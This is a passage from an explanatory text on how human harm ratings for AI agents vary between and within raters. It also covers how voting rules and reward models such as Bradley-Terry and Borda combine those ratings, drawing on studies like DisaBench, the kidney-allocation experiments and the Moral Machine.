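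Prompts about harm to children, self-harm and crime got higher ratings, while those about psychological or social harm tended to get lower ones. People who used social media often or had experienced toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings on average. Men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones.

People may differ more than these results suggest. The researchers chose prompts to cover the whole range of harm, which guarantees a lot of variation between prompts, and they point out that this limits how much traits could explain. Traits can also have opposite effects that cancel out in an average. For example, people whose values leaned towards authority and power gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children and to fairness. These effects were small, and every model left most of the variation unexplained. Knowing a rater's traits therefore gives an operator only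 a rough idea of how that person will rate an action.

Knowing how a person has rated other things is more useful. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict their ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, almost a quarter less than the 25.4 points when it saw the group's average ratings instead. The group averages hardly helped, since the error with no examples was 26.3 points.

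The remaining error is still large, given that an error of 15 points was enough to let the agent delete the backups in the disk example. GPT-5, a newer model, was also off by almost 20 points, so the problem may be the ratings rather than the model's ability. Some of the remaining error may come from people who would not give the same answer twice.

### Why agreement differs between studies

Other studies report much lower agreement than the 0.80 in the Appen study. *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps people who build AI applications foresee harm. Participants listed 989 possible harms, and seven people with experience in responsible AI rated them, with three raters per harm. They used a four-point scale to rate how far they agreed that each harm was likely and that it would be severe. Weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, barely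 better than chance.

One participant wrote that a wrong summary of an article might damage a journalist's reputation. The three raters rated this harm 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters who gave the higher scores may have known something about how journalists use such summaries.

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) studied harm to disabled people. Four raters, who between them had experience of several kinds of disability, scored the harmfulness of 175 prompts from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.632. When they rated the severity of particular aspects of the harm, such as its legal consequences, alpha was between 0.43 and 0.56. Two raters also labelled each of 525 AI responses to these prompts as harmful or safe. The two labels matched for 73% of the responses, but average kappa was 0.31. About 210 responses were labelled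 harmful by at least one rater, and only 67 by both.

Kappa and alpha are different measures, and these studies differ in almost every respect, so we can't attribute the gaps between their figures to any one cause. The mix of items is probably the most important difference. Participants had already proposed every item on the *FARSIGHT* list as a harm, so the raters had no harmless items to agree about. The Appen raters saw answers ranging from polite refusals to extremely harmful ones.

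The two groups of raters also had different amounts of detail to work with. The Appen raters read an actual response and used a scale that defined each step. "Moderately harmful", for example, meant noticeable harm that people could manage with some effort. The *FARSIGHT* raters could read about the AI feature and see its prompt, but they had only a brief description of each possible harm and had to imagine how it would unfold. Two raters who pictured different journalists would naturally give different scores.

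Agreement depends on the type of harm, even when the instructions stay the same. In the disability study, agreement about responses was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was much lower for pity (kappa 0.09) and for erasure, meaning ignoring a disability where it is relevant (kappa 0.18). This comparison is better evidence than one between studies because the same team of raters used the same definitions throughout. But pity and erasure had only about 30 responses each, and kappa is unstable with so few.

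An operator cannot expect the alpha from a published study to hold when people review an agent's actions. Most of what an office agent does is harmless, which lowers alpha, and the rest includes cases that raters have never discussed. A more useful test would be to have several people rate a sample of the agent's own proposed actions, including many near the limit, and then to count how often the raters disagree about whether an action exceeds it.

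### Same order, different limits

Raters can give different scores and still agree about which things are worse. The four raters in the disability study had median scores ranging from 2 to 4 for the same prompts. Yet when Kim and colleagues compared how the raters ordered the twelve categories of harm, the rank correlation was 0.99, so the strict and lenient raters had much the same idea of which kinds of harm were worst. This does not show that they would put individual prompts in the same order, because the category order is based on averages over ten or more prompts, in which the quirks of single ratings cancel out.

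This kind of agreement may be enough for an agent that only has to choose the least harmful of several options, but it is not enough for one that refuses every prompt scored above a harm limit. If the limit is 3, an agent using the strictest rater's scores, whose median is 4, refuses at least half of the prompts, while an agent using the most lenient rater's scores, whose median is 2, accepts at least half.

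One response is to block the worst tenth of each rater's list, so that raters who rank the items in the same order block the same ones. But a ranking does not show whether any of the items are too harmful.

Another way to handle differences between raters is to have everyone score the same reference cases and then adjust each person's scale until the scores match. This is reasonable if a strict rater's 4 and a lenient rater's 2 express the same opinion. If the strict rater would forbid more, the adjustment erases a real disagreement. An operator cannot tell which is true from the scores alone, but could find out by describing a few concrete cases and asking each rater whether the agent should go ahead. If the strict and lenient raters refuse the same cases, they differ only in how they use numbers.

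### Error or a difference in values?

Developers have often treated disagreement between raters as error. They have assumed that each item has a correct rating, which raters miss through haste or misunderstanding, and that better instructions, more training or more raters will fix the problem. Li and colleagues share a newer view that much disagreement reflects real differences in what people value, and that a system should represent those differences. If half of a group rates an action at 10 and the other half at 90, the average of 50 doesn't reflect anyone's opinion.

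The choice between these views can change a result considerably. In the disability study, the two raters disagreed about 143 of the 525 responses. The share of harmful responses is 13% if both raters must call a response harmful, and 40% if one is enough. Kim and colleagues gave the disputed cases to a fifth person, who called 57 of them harmful, which brought the total to 24%. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but it is harder to defend if the raters disagreed because of their different life experiences. The fifth person was an expert in testing AI systems but had no experience of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms.

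In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model predicted a person's ratings better when it saw examples of that person's other ratings. Careless ratings follow no pattern, so this gain shows that at least some disagreement between raters is systematic. It does not show that differences in values are the cause, because a model could also improve by learning that one person rarely goes above 60. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 only a written summary of each person's values, its average error was 23.3 points, so the summary helped less than the ratings did. That would make sense if raters differ partly in how they use the scale, although the summaries may have been poor.

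Carelessness should affect every subject, so disagreement concentrated in certain subjects also suggests another cause. Kim and colleagues argue that people disagree about pity because disabled people themselves dispute where sympathy becomes condescension, not because the definitions were vague. This is plausible, but any definition is easier to apply to a burnt hand than to a condescending tone. They also report that each rater gave the highest scores to harms close to their own experience, which fits the idea that background matters but is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect agreement about the order of the categories. The sample was also tiny, and all three authors were among the raters.

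Some raters disagree because they know different things, not because they are careless or hold different values. One prompt in the disability study came from someone who felt unsafe leaving the house and asked for a list of everything that could go wrong. Many people would consider a thorough list helpful, but someone who knows about agoraphobia, an anxiety disorder that can keep people at home, would recognise that the list could make the fear worse. Raters who disagree in this way may care equally about the person who asked, and an explanation might be enough for them to agree.

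Raters can also disagree because their communities have different norms. "Handicapped" is offensive in English, but its French equivalent is a standard official term, so two raters can give opposite answers that are each correct for their own community. Telling raters who the audience is might resolve this, but more training would not.

The most direct way to test whether raters disagree because of their values would be to give them the missing facts, let them ask what the question means, and have them rate the items again. Any disagreement that disappeared would have come from ignorance or misunderstanding, and any that remained would more likely reflect different values. None of these studies ran this test. Wang and colleagues conclude from earlier research that more or better raters cannot solve the problem, but their own raters shared a profession and worked from brief descriptions of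 the harms. Different assumptions about the missing details could explain much of their disagreement. The translators in the earlier experiment also agreed more once they saw two translations side by side, although their values had not changed.

Where values do differ, an agent could predict each user's harm ratings and apply a personal limit. This suits risks that fall mainly on the user, such as crude jokes or upsetting medical detail, but not harm to other people. In another of the examples that guided Li and colleagues' language model, a user asks for five fake one-star reviews to ruin a local café's reputation. An accurate prediction of that user's rating would show only how little the user minds harm that falls on the café's owner.

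## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

Stability is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same item again. It differs from agreement between raters, because a rater can be perfectly stable and disagree with everyone else. Two raters with the same views can also disagree, because each sometimes gives an answer that doesn't match those views. If each does this independently on one yes/no question in ten, they will agree on only 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An operator who saw 18% disagreement might wrongly conclude that the raters' values differ.

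### Repeating the question

To test whether raters give the same answer twice, researchers mix a few repeated items in with new ones and reorder the details so that raters are less likely to recognise them. Raters may remember and copy their earlier answer if the repeat comes too soon, but after several months they may have good reason to change it. When answers differ within a session, the cause is mostly slips, tiredness or close calls, since few people change their values that quickly. Differences between answers given on different days can also reflect real changes of opinion.

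For a choice between two options, a common measure is:

stability = (times the rater gave their more common answer) / (times the rater saw the item).

Someone who picks the same option 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who chose by coin toss all ten times would average about 62%, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. A stability of 80% is therefore less than halfway from chance to perfect.

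### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

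On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent in the two easiest comparisons, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were more evenly balanced. Participants who considered more features also changed their answers more often.

Keswani and colleagues argue that these patterns show more than random noise, because how often people change their answers depends on how they make the decision. But noise alone would produce some of the same results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, even a person with fixed values will change their answer more often when they value the two options almost equally.

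Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) found much the same in an earlier and smaller project, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They ran two kidney studies with up to ten sessions over two weeks, and analysed 19 people in one and 52 in the other. When nearly everyone preferred the same patient, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The abstract gives a rate of changed answers of 10–18% in controversial cases. The paper defines a case as controversial if less than 75% of choices went to the same patient, and the four cases that met this definition had rates between 10% and 14%.

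Carelessness does not seem to explain most of these changes. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it less than 2% of the time, so few of the changes are likely to be misclicks. They also took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In one controversial case, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones. This suggests that participants were hesitating over a close call more than rushing, although distraction can also slow people down.

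Ordinary raters may be less consistent than the people whose answers Keswani and colleagues analyzed. Fewer than a third of the study's 1,410 participants met the conditions for the analysis, and those who kept coming back were probably more careful than most. None of them was deciding about a real patient, and doctors might answer differently.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to people's choices and checked how often the models picked the same patient. In the larger study, models of the same person, each based on a different session, agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons. Models of different people, based on all of each person's sessions, agreed on 73%. This gap may understate how much more consistent people are with themselves than with each other, because models based on a single session have less data and are less precise. Even single-session models of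 a simulated chooser who never broke a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time.

Instability also makes people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how stable their answers were and how much models of their choices changed between sessions. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on all participants' choices.

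A model can learn a rater's values correctly and still have a higher error rate if the rater answers inconsistently. If someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be wrong 15% of the time. But errors for the least stable group tended to grow as more questions separated the test from the training data. The increase was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. This growth is better evidence of a real change, because constant noise would have raised errors equally throughout.

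### Answers without opinions

Some people may change their answer because they never had an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly related from one time to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to ratings of AI. They distinguish four kinds of response and illustrate them with PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person scored identical replies to the same message at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases by hand.

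| Kind of response | Meaning | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but answers anyway | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The score reflects confusion or a flaw in the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
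| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the question when people construct preferences, fix the task when it causes artefacts, and train on genuine preferences. However, repeat tests can't detect a rater who misunderstands the question the same way every time, such as someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

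The counts in the table do not show how common each kind is, because the researchers looked only at cases where the scores had changed. They also inferred the rater's state of mind from the content. They classified every inconsistent score for a greeting or similar pleasantry as a non-attitude, reasoning that nobody could plausibly have a preference about it. That is reasonable for "Hello", but the same polite reply may deserve different scores in a good conversation and a frustrating one.

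Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether rewording a request changed its harm rating, using three pairs of prompts from PluriHarms that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. Averages can hide these changes. For a pair about finding security weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their rating by that much, but the average ratings were 48 and 49.

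Some of the differences may have been justified. One prompt asked how to raise a nuclear reactor's reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the paired prompt asked how to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating was 15 points lower for the second prompt, so many raters may have thought it less dangerous. The raters never saw exactly the same prompt twice, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of wording from raters' ordinary inconsistency.

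### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Since PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, they measured inconsistency in another way. They grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

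inconsistency = (variance of the rater's ratings within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of that rater's ratings).

A variance ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme are about as spread out as ratings picked at random from everything that person rated. The researchers treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

This ratio reflects how much a rater's ratings vary within a theme, not whether the rater would give the same ratings again. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should give different ratings within a theme. Suppose one rater judges what each prompt asks for and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in every theme. Another goes by topic alone and rates everything about crime 90 and everything about privacy 20. The first rater has a ratio of about 1 and the second has a ratio of 0, even if both would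 repeat every rating exactly a week later.

The figures for the effect of filtering also need correcting. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the raters. If the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To reach each verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Seventeen verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. If they used all 150 prompts, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. The published 18.6% is close to the total for both experiments, 28 out of 150. Removing a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, but the researchers don't report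 that comparison.

Filtering out raters with high inconsistency ratios could remove a legitimate minority view. Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a strong correlation of −0.65), and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. Another possibility is that people who treat whole topics as dangerous have low ratios and high ratings, while people who look for harmless requests within those topics have high ratios and lower ratings. Removing the second group would make an agent more cautious, but an operator who wants that can lower the harm limit openly. Filtering would probably not remove mainly one social group, since age, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio. The researchers leave open whether it would produce better reward models.

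Filtering raters by whether they repeat their answers is fairer to dissenters, because someone who consistently gives an unpopular answer will pass. But it can favour people who decide in simple ways. In Keswani and colleagues' data, people who weighed more features gave less stable answers, so a strict cut-off would keep more of those who relied on one or two. Operators could reduce this problem by testing attention with clear cases, where a changed answer is hard to justify, and not penalising changes in close cases.

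Checking whether raters repeat their own answers need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge any one rater. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

### When a rater changes an answer

Suppose a rater scores the harm of deleting the old backups at 40 on Monday and 16 on Thursday, and the agent's harm limit is 30. If the rater was tired on Thursday and skimmed the description, the agent should use 40 and leave the backups alone. But if the rater had learned that other copies exist, the agent should use 16, which permits deletion.

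Averaging the two ratings gives 28, so the agent deletes the backups even if the 16 was a tired mistake. Averaging works well when a person has one settled view and errs randomly in both directions, especially with more than two answers. If the person has changed their mind, it works badly because it mixes their current view with one they have abandoned.

When a rater's answers change, whether to keep the later one depends on why they changed. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the more stable participants came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. The researchers suggest that mental fatigue may have led these people to take shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers deserve more weight. But the participants may also have worked out what mattered to them, which would make the later answers better. The gaps of about two days between sessions are some evidence against ordinary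 tiredness, since participants had time to recover, though they may have grown bored with the study. Comparing the start and end of each session would help, because tiredness should build up during a session and fade before the next one, while a considered change should last.

The rater could also look at both answers, think again and say which one they stand by. This is the most direct way to separate a mistake from a change of mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers need people's reasons because choices alone cannot reveal why an answer changed. But asking for reasons is slow, and people's accounts of their own reasons can be wrong. The participants with the most stable answers tended to say that they weighed more features than their choices suggested. A rater who never had a view about a greeting may also invent one when asked to reflect.

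Finally, developers can treat the variation as information about how strong a preference is. A person who chooses A over B three times out of four may have a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading when the person is weighing real considerations differently at different times, but not when the person has no preference or is reacting to irrelevant wording. Boerstler and colleagues add that someone who is indifferent between two patients can switch between them without changing their values, although the choice still matters to the patients.

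Fatigue can make a strong preference look weak. A rater who always chooses A when fresh but answers at random when tired will choose A 75% of the time if they are tired for half of the questions. A change of mind can also look like indifference. The stability formula gives both AAAABBBB and ABBABAAB 50% because each contains four As and four Bs, but the first sequence suggests that the rater changed their mind, while the second suggests a close call or noise. Developers therefore need to record when the rater gave each answer, as well as the answer itself.

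## Combining many ratings into one

An agent that asks five people to rate an action needs an aggregation rule to turn their ratings into a single answer. Raters disagree for reasons ranging from haste to different values, and each rule handles disagreement differently, so the choice of rule can change what the agent does even when the ratings stay the same.

### Five raters and three options

Suppose five raters give three options outcome values from 0 to 100. Three raters value A at 95, B at 70 and C at 60. The other two agree about B and C but value A at 0.

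| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | raters who put the option first | 3 | 2 | 0 | A |
| Median | the middle value when sorted | 95 | 70 | 60 | A |
| Mean | the sum divided by the number of raters | 57 | 70 | 60 | B |
| Borda count | one point for each option a rater ranks lower | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Worst-off rule | the lowest value from any rater | 0 | 70 | 60 | B |

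The two raters who reject A could raise their ratings of it from 0 to 69 without changing the majority vote or the median, because neither depends on how strongly they object. The mean does depend on this, and A would win under it if both raised their ratings to 33. Under the worst-off rule, one mild objection can be enough to defeat A. If four raters gave A 100 and one gave it 69, B would still win, and four people would each give up 30 points to spare one person the loss of one point.

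Each rule also assumes something about how one person's scale relates to another's. The mean assumes that a ten-point difference means the same to everyone. If the two objectors avoid extreme scores and write 35 where others would write 0, A's mean rises to 71 and A wins. A rater who scores every option 10 points lower doesn't affect the ranking by mean, because all three means fall equally. But that rater can distort the median and the worst-off rule, which assume that one person's 40 is worse than another's 50.

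Majority vote and the Borda count use only each person's ranking, so they need no common scale, but they ignore how far apart the ratings are. In the Borda count, an option gets one point less for each step down a ranking, whether the rating drops from 70 to 60 or from 60 to 0.

### What more raters buy

If raters make independent errors, combining their ratings cancels some of the errors out. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, gives the gain for averages. If one rater has reliability r, meaning that two raters' scores for the same items have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has reliability

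kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A single-rater reliability of 0.24 is poor, but combining ratings raises it to about 0.49 with three raters and 0.76 with ten. Each extra rater adds less than the one before, so reaching 0.90 would take 29 raters.

If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4%, so their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such raters, the figure is 94.2%. But if raters are usually wrong, voting lowers accuracy. When each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

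A veto does not have to require a majority. Suppose each of five raters flags 80% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones, again independently.

| Flags needed to block an action | Harmful actions that pass | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |

An operator who fears harm much more than delay would probably let one or two flags block an action. Letting a single flag block it is the worst-off rule applied to harm, and with a large panel that would block almost every action.

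All these gains disappear if raters share a mistake. Suppose deleting the old backups deserves a harm rating of 40, but raters think only about tonight and rate it 25 on average. If their ratings follow a bell curve around 25 with a standard deviation of 15, one rating has a 37% chance of exceeding the harm limit of 30 and blocking the deletion. The average of 36 ratings has only a 2% chance, because averaging reduces the random errors that sometimes pushed a rating over the limit but leaves the shared one. The panel's reliability still rises, because two panels that make the same mistake agree with each other.

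Majority votes also can't correct errors that all raters share. Suppose one case in ten misleads every rater, the raters err independently in the rest, and each is right in 80% of all cases. The majority is then right 86.9% of the time with three raters and 89.0% with five. Adding more raters cannot raise this above 90%.

Some models give more weight to accurate raters. The best known is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979 to reconcile conflicting medical records. It needs no answer key. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote on each item, and estimates how often each rater gives each wrong answer. It then re-estimates the correct answers, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

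In the simplest case, with yes/no questions and both answers equally likely, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 95% rater outvotes three 70% raters. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every item has a correct answer and that raters err independently. If most raters share a mistake, the few who avoid it look inaccurate, so the model gives them less weight and the mistake becomes harder to correct. Raters with unusual values get less weight for the same reason. To find a shared mistake, the operator has to compare the ratings with evidence other than ratings, such as what happened after similar actions in the past.

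### One score for everybody

A reward model also combines raters' judgments, because it learns a single score for each response from many people's comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that when the model is fitted without data on who made each comparison, its Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give every response its own score.

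*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that applies the theory of collective decisions to AI. It includes a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank options by their actual average win rates. At those scores, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. An option's average win rate is its Borda count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

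In the example with five raters, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of B and C, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, and C averages 20%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives B a score of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A.

Developers often replace the comparisons for each pair with the majority's answer before they fit the scores, because they consider the minority's answers noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the aggregation rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A now comes first because it beats both B and C, so replacing the comparisons has reversed the result.

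The result can also depend on which other options are on the list. If nobody had proposed C, A would beat B by three votes to two. A would also win if someone added three near-identical versions of A and raters split evenly among the copies, because most of B's comparisons would then be against versions of A. This problem can arise in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity.

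The main consequence for minorities is that their strong preferences count for too little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing the information and 20% gain 50. Showing it adds an average of 9.2 points per user, but users prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

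More data of the same kind would not help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the fitted scores give the right order when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every option. The order can be wrong when disagreement is concentrated on particular options, as it is on A. Giving extreme preferences less weight is not always bad, since a system that followed whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

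Their own method estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one score, which makes disagreement visible. They trained it on a dataset in which half the comparisons favour the more helpful response and half the more harmless one, then tested it on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. When the researchers judged each answer by the lowest 1% of its range, the better version of their method did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy at picking helpful responses was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. When they used the middle of the range instead, the same version scored the harmful answer higher for 32.1% of the jailbreak prompts, which was worse than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from caution about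 disputed answers, much as under the worst-off rule.

### When every rater agrees and the model does not

A reward model must score responses that nobody has rated, so it computes scores from features of the text rather than setting each response's score independently. This can violate even a basic requirement of voting rules, known as Pareto optimality, that if every rater ranks one response above another, the combined ranking must too. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that fitting such a model with Bradley–Terry, or with a broad family of similar methods, can violate Pareto optimality.

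The proof uses abstract features, but length and politeness can illustrate it. A larger group of raters likes long answers and likes polite ones even more, while a smaller group dislikes length and does not care about politeness. If one response is slightly shorter and slightly politer than another, the larger group prefers it because it is politer, and the smaller group prefers it because it is shorter. But the weights that best fit all the comparisons together can reward length and give politeness too little weight, so the model ranks the shorter, politer response lower.

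Ge and colleagues also test the requirement that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it should do so. Bradley–Terry fitting fails this too. They propose a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. Of the options the model can place in each position, it picks the one that beats the most other options by majority, and it never ranks an option above another that every rater prefers to it.

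These proofs show that failures can happen, but Ge and colleagues do not claim that their rule would train a better chatbot, and unanimity is rare in a large group. A later paper closer to practice, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), describes an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than Bradley–Terry fitting on both artificial and real preference data.

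### How much value comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from using only comparisons between responses. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. In their model, each person gives every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to an individual Bradley–Terry model, where a number β sets how sharply choices reflect values. At β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

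If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is 2.53 at β = 5. To see why, suppose 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, and the rest value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group nearly always picks the special response, while the large group picks against it only slightly more than half the time. The two effects cancel, so every comparison splits evenly and no method can tell which response is special. Yet its average value is about 0.025, compared with 0.010 for the others.

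For the Borda count, and so for an idealised reward model, Gölz and colleagues prove only that distortion is at most the square of that figure, or 6.4 at β = 5. They also prove that its distortion is always worse than the best possible. A rule called maximal lotteries has the best guarantee. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option would beat the pick more often than lose to it. When one option beats every other by majority, the rule always picks that option. Nash learning from human feedback, an existing training method, applies the same idea to language models.

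A worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to typical results. With the five raters, maximal lotteries would choose A, whose mean value is 57, while the Borda count would choose B, whose mean is 70. In the example with the special response, the ratio of 2.5 also comes from average values close to zero, so the loss is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. When training must keep the new model close to the original, as developers usually require, distortion for the standard method can grow exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same.

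Collecting a little more information from each person may help as much as changing the rule for combining ratings. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a group that is indifferent between two responses from one that is bitterly split, because both produce a 50–50 result. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of raters in the group, and developers can then apply whatever rule they think is fair. The stated payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected measure more directly how strongly people feel.

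### Crowds that vote on moral choices

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) made the largest attempt to automate moral choices by voting. They used 18,254,285 comparisons made by 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine website, about 14 each. They fitted a model of each person's preferences from features such as the number and age of the victims, then averaged these models into one model of society. When a car faces an unavoidable crash and the law does not settle what to do, the system uses this model to predict how everyone would rank the options, then holds a vote with the predicted rankings.

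Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system, since majority vote, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and others all accept the same winner. These rules disagree in the example with five raters, but the theorem holds because the summary model assumes that opinions about every option spread around a typical value in the same bell-shaped way. The model therefore cannot represent an option that three people love and two reject. Averaging the individual models, which happens before the voting rule is applied, is the more important choice.

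Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examine that averaging step in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* They imagine two groups, each with uniform preferences, and count how often the smaller one wins when the groups disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' preferences diverge. By their formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes if the groups agree on half of all choices, and about 13% if they agree on only a sixth. Whether this is unfair depends on the alternative, because the minority would win no disputes if each were decided by a separate majority vote. Feffer and colleagues also show that groups can gain by misreporting their preferences.

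Mandel and colleagues criticise the Moral Machine for a different reason. Its dilemmas are fictional, and whoever simplifies a real problem influences the answers. They instead gave their crowd randomly chosen situations from a real teaching system, aiming to stop the software from doing things such as teaching false mathematics. People judged single cases and could also write general rules about forbidden actions, using an interface that required no programming.

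The rule-writing interface and new ways of filtering out workers who did poor work significantly improved the quality of the constraints and the use of workers' time. One rule can cover thousands of situations that nobody has time to rate, but a mistake in the rule affects all of them. Filters usually test workers on questions that an expert has already answered, but Mandel and colleagues' filters needed no extra expert answers.

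Researchers can also ask people which rule they find fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared adding up the benefits to each group with multiplying them, a rule known as the Nash product. In one scenario, one proposal saves three equal groups $1, $101 and $101 on medical visits, and another saves each group $51. The unequal proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the equal one has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201. The product penalises options that leave one group with almost nothing, but unlike the worst-off rule it still counts everyone's gains.

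When the two rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the highest Nash product. This is evidence against treating the sum as the obvious default. But the question used the phrase "best compromise", which may itself suggest an equal split. Some participants also saw each proposal as a box whose volume was the product of the three benefits, though others saw a different chart or none. The worst-off rule would also select the equal proposal in this scenario. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred the largest total to the worst-off rule, which suggests that people want to protect the worst-off group, but not if doing so lowers the total too much.

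### Can combining opinions settle a moral question?

Noothigattu and colleagues argue that when nobody has formally specified the correct ethical principles, machines can still make ethical decisions by combining people's opinions on the dilemmas. They also cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that the combined view may be morally better than any individual's, because personal moral mistakes cancel out.

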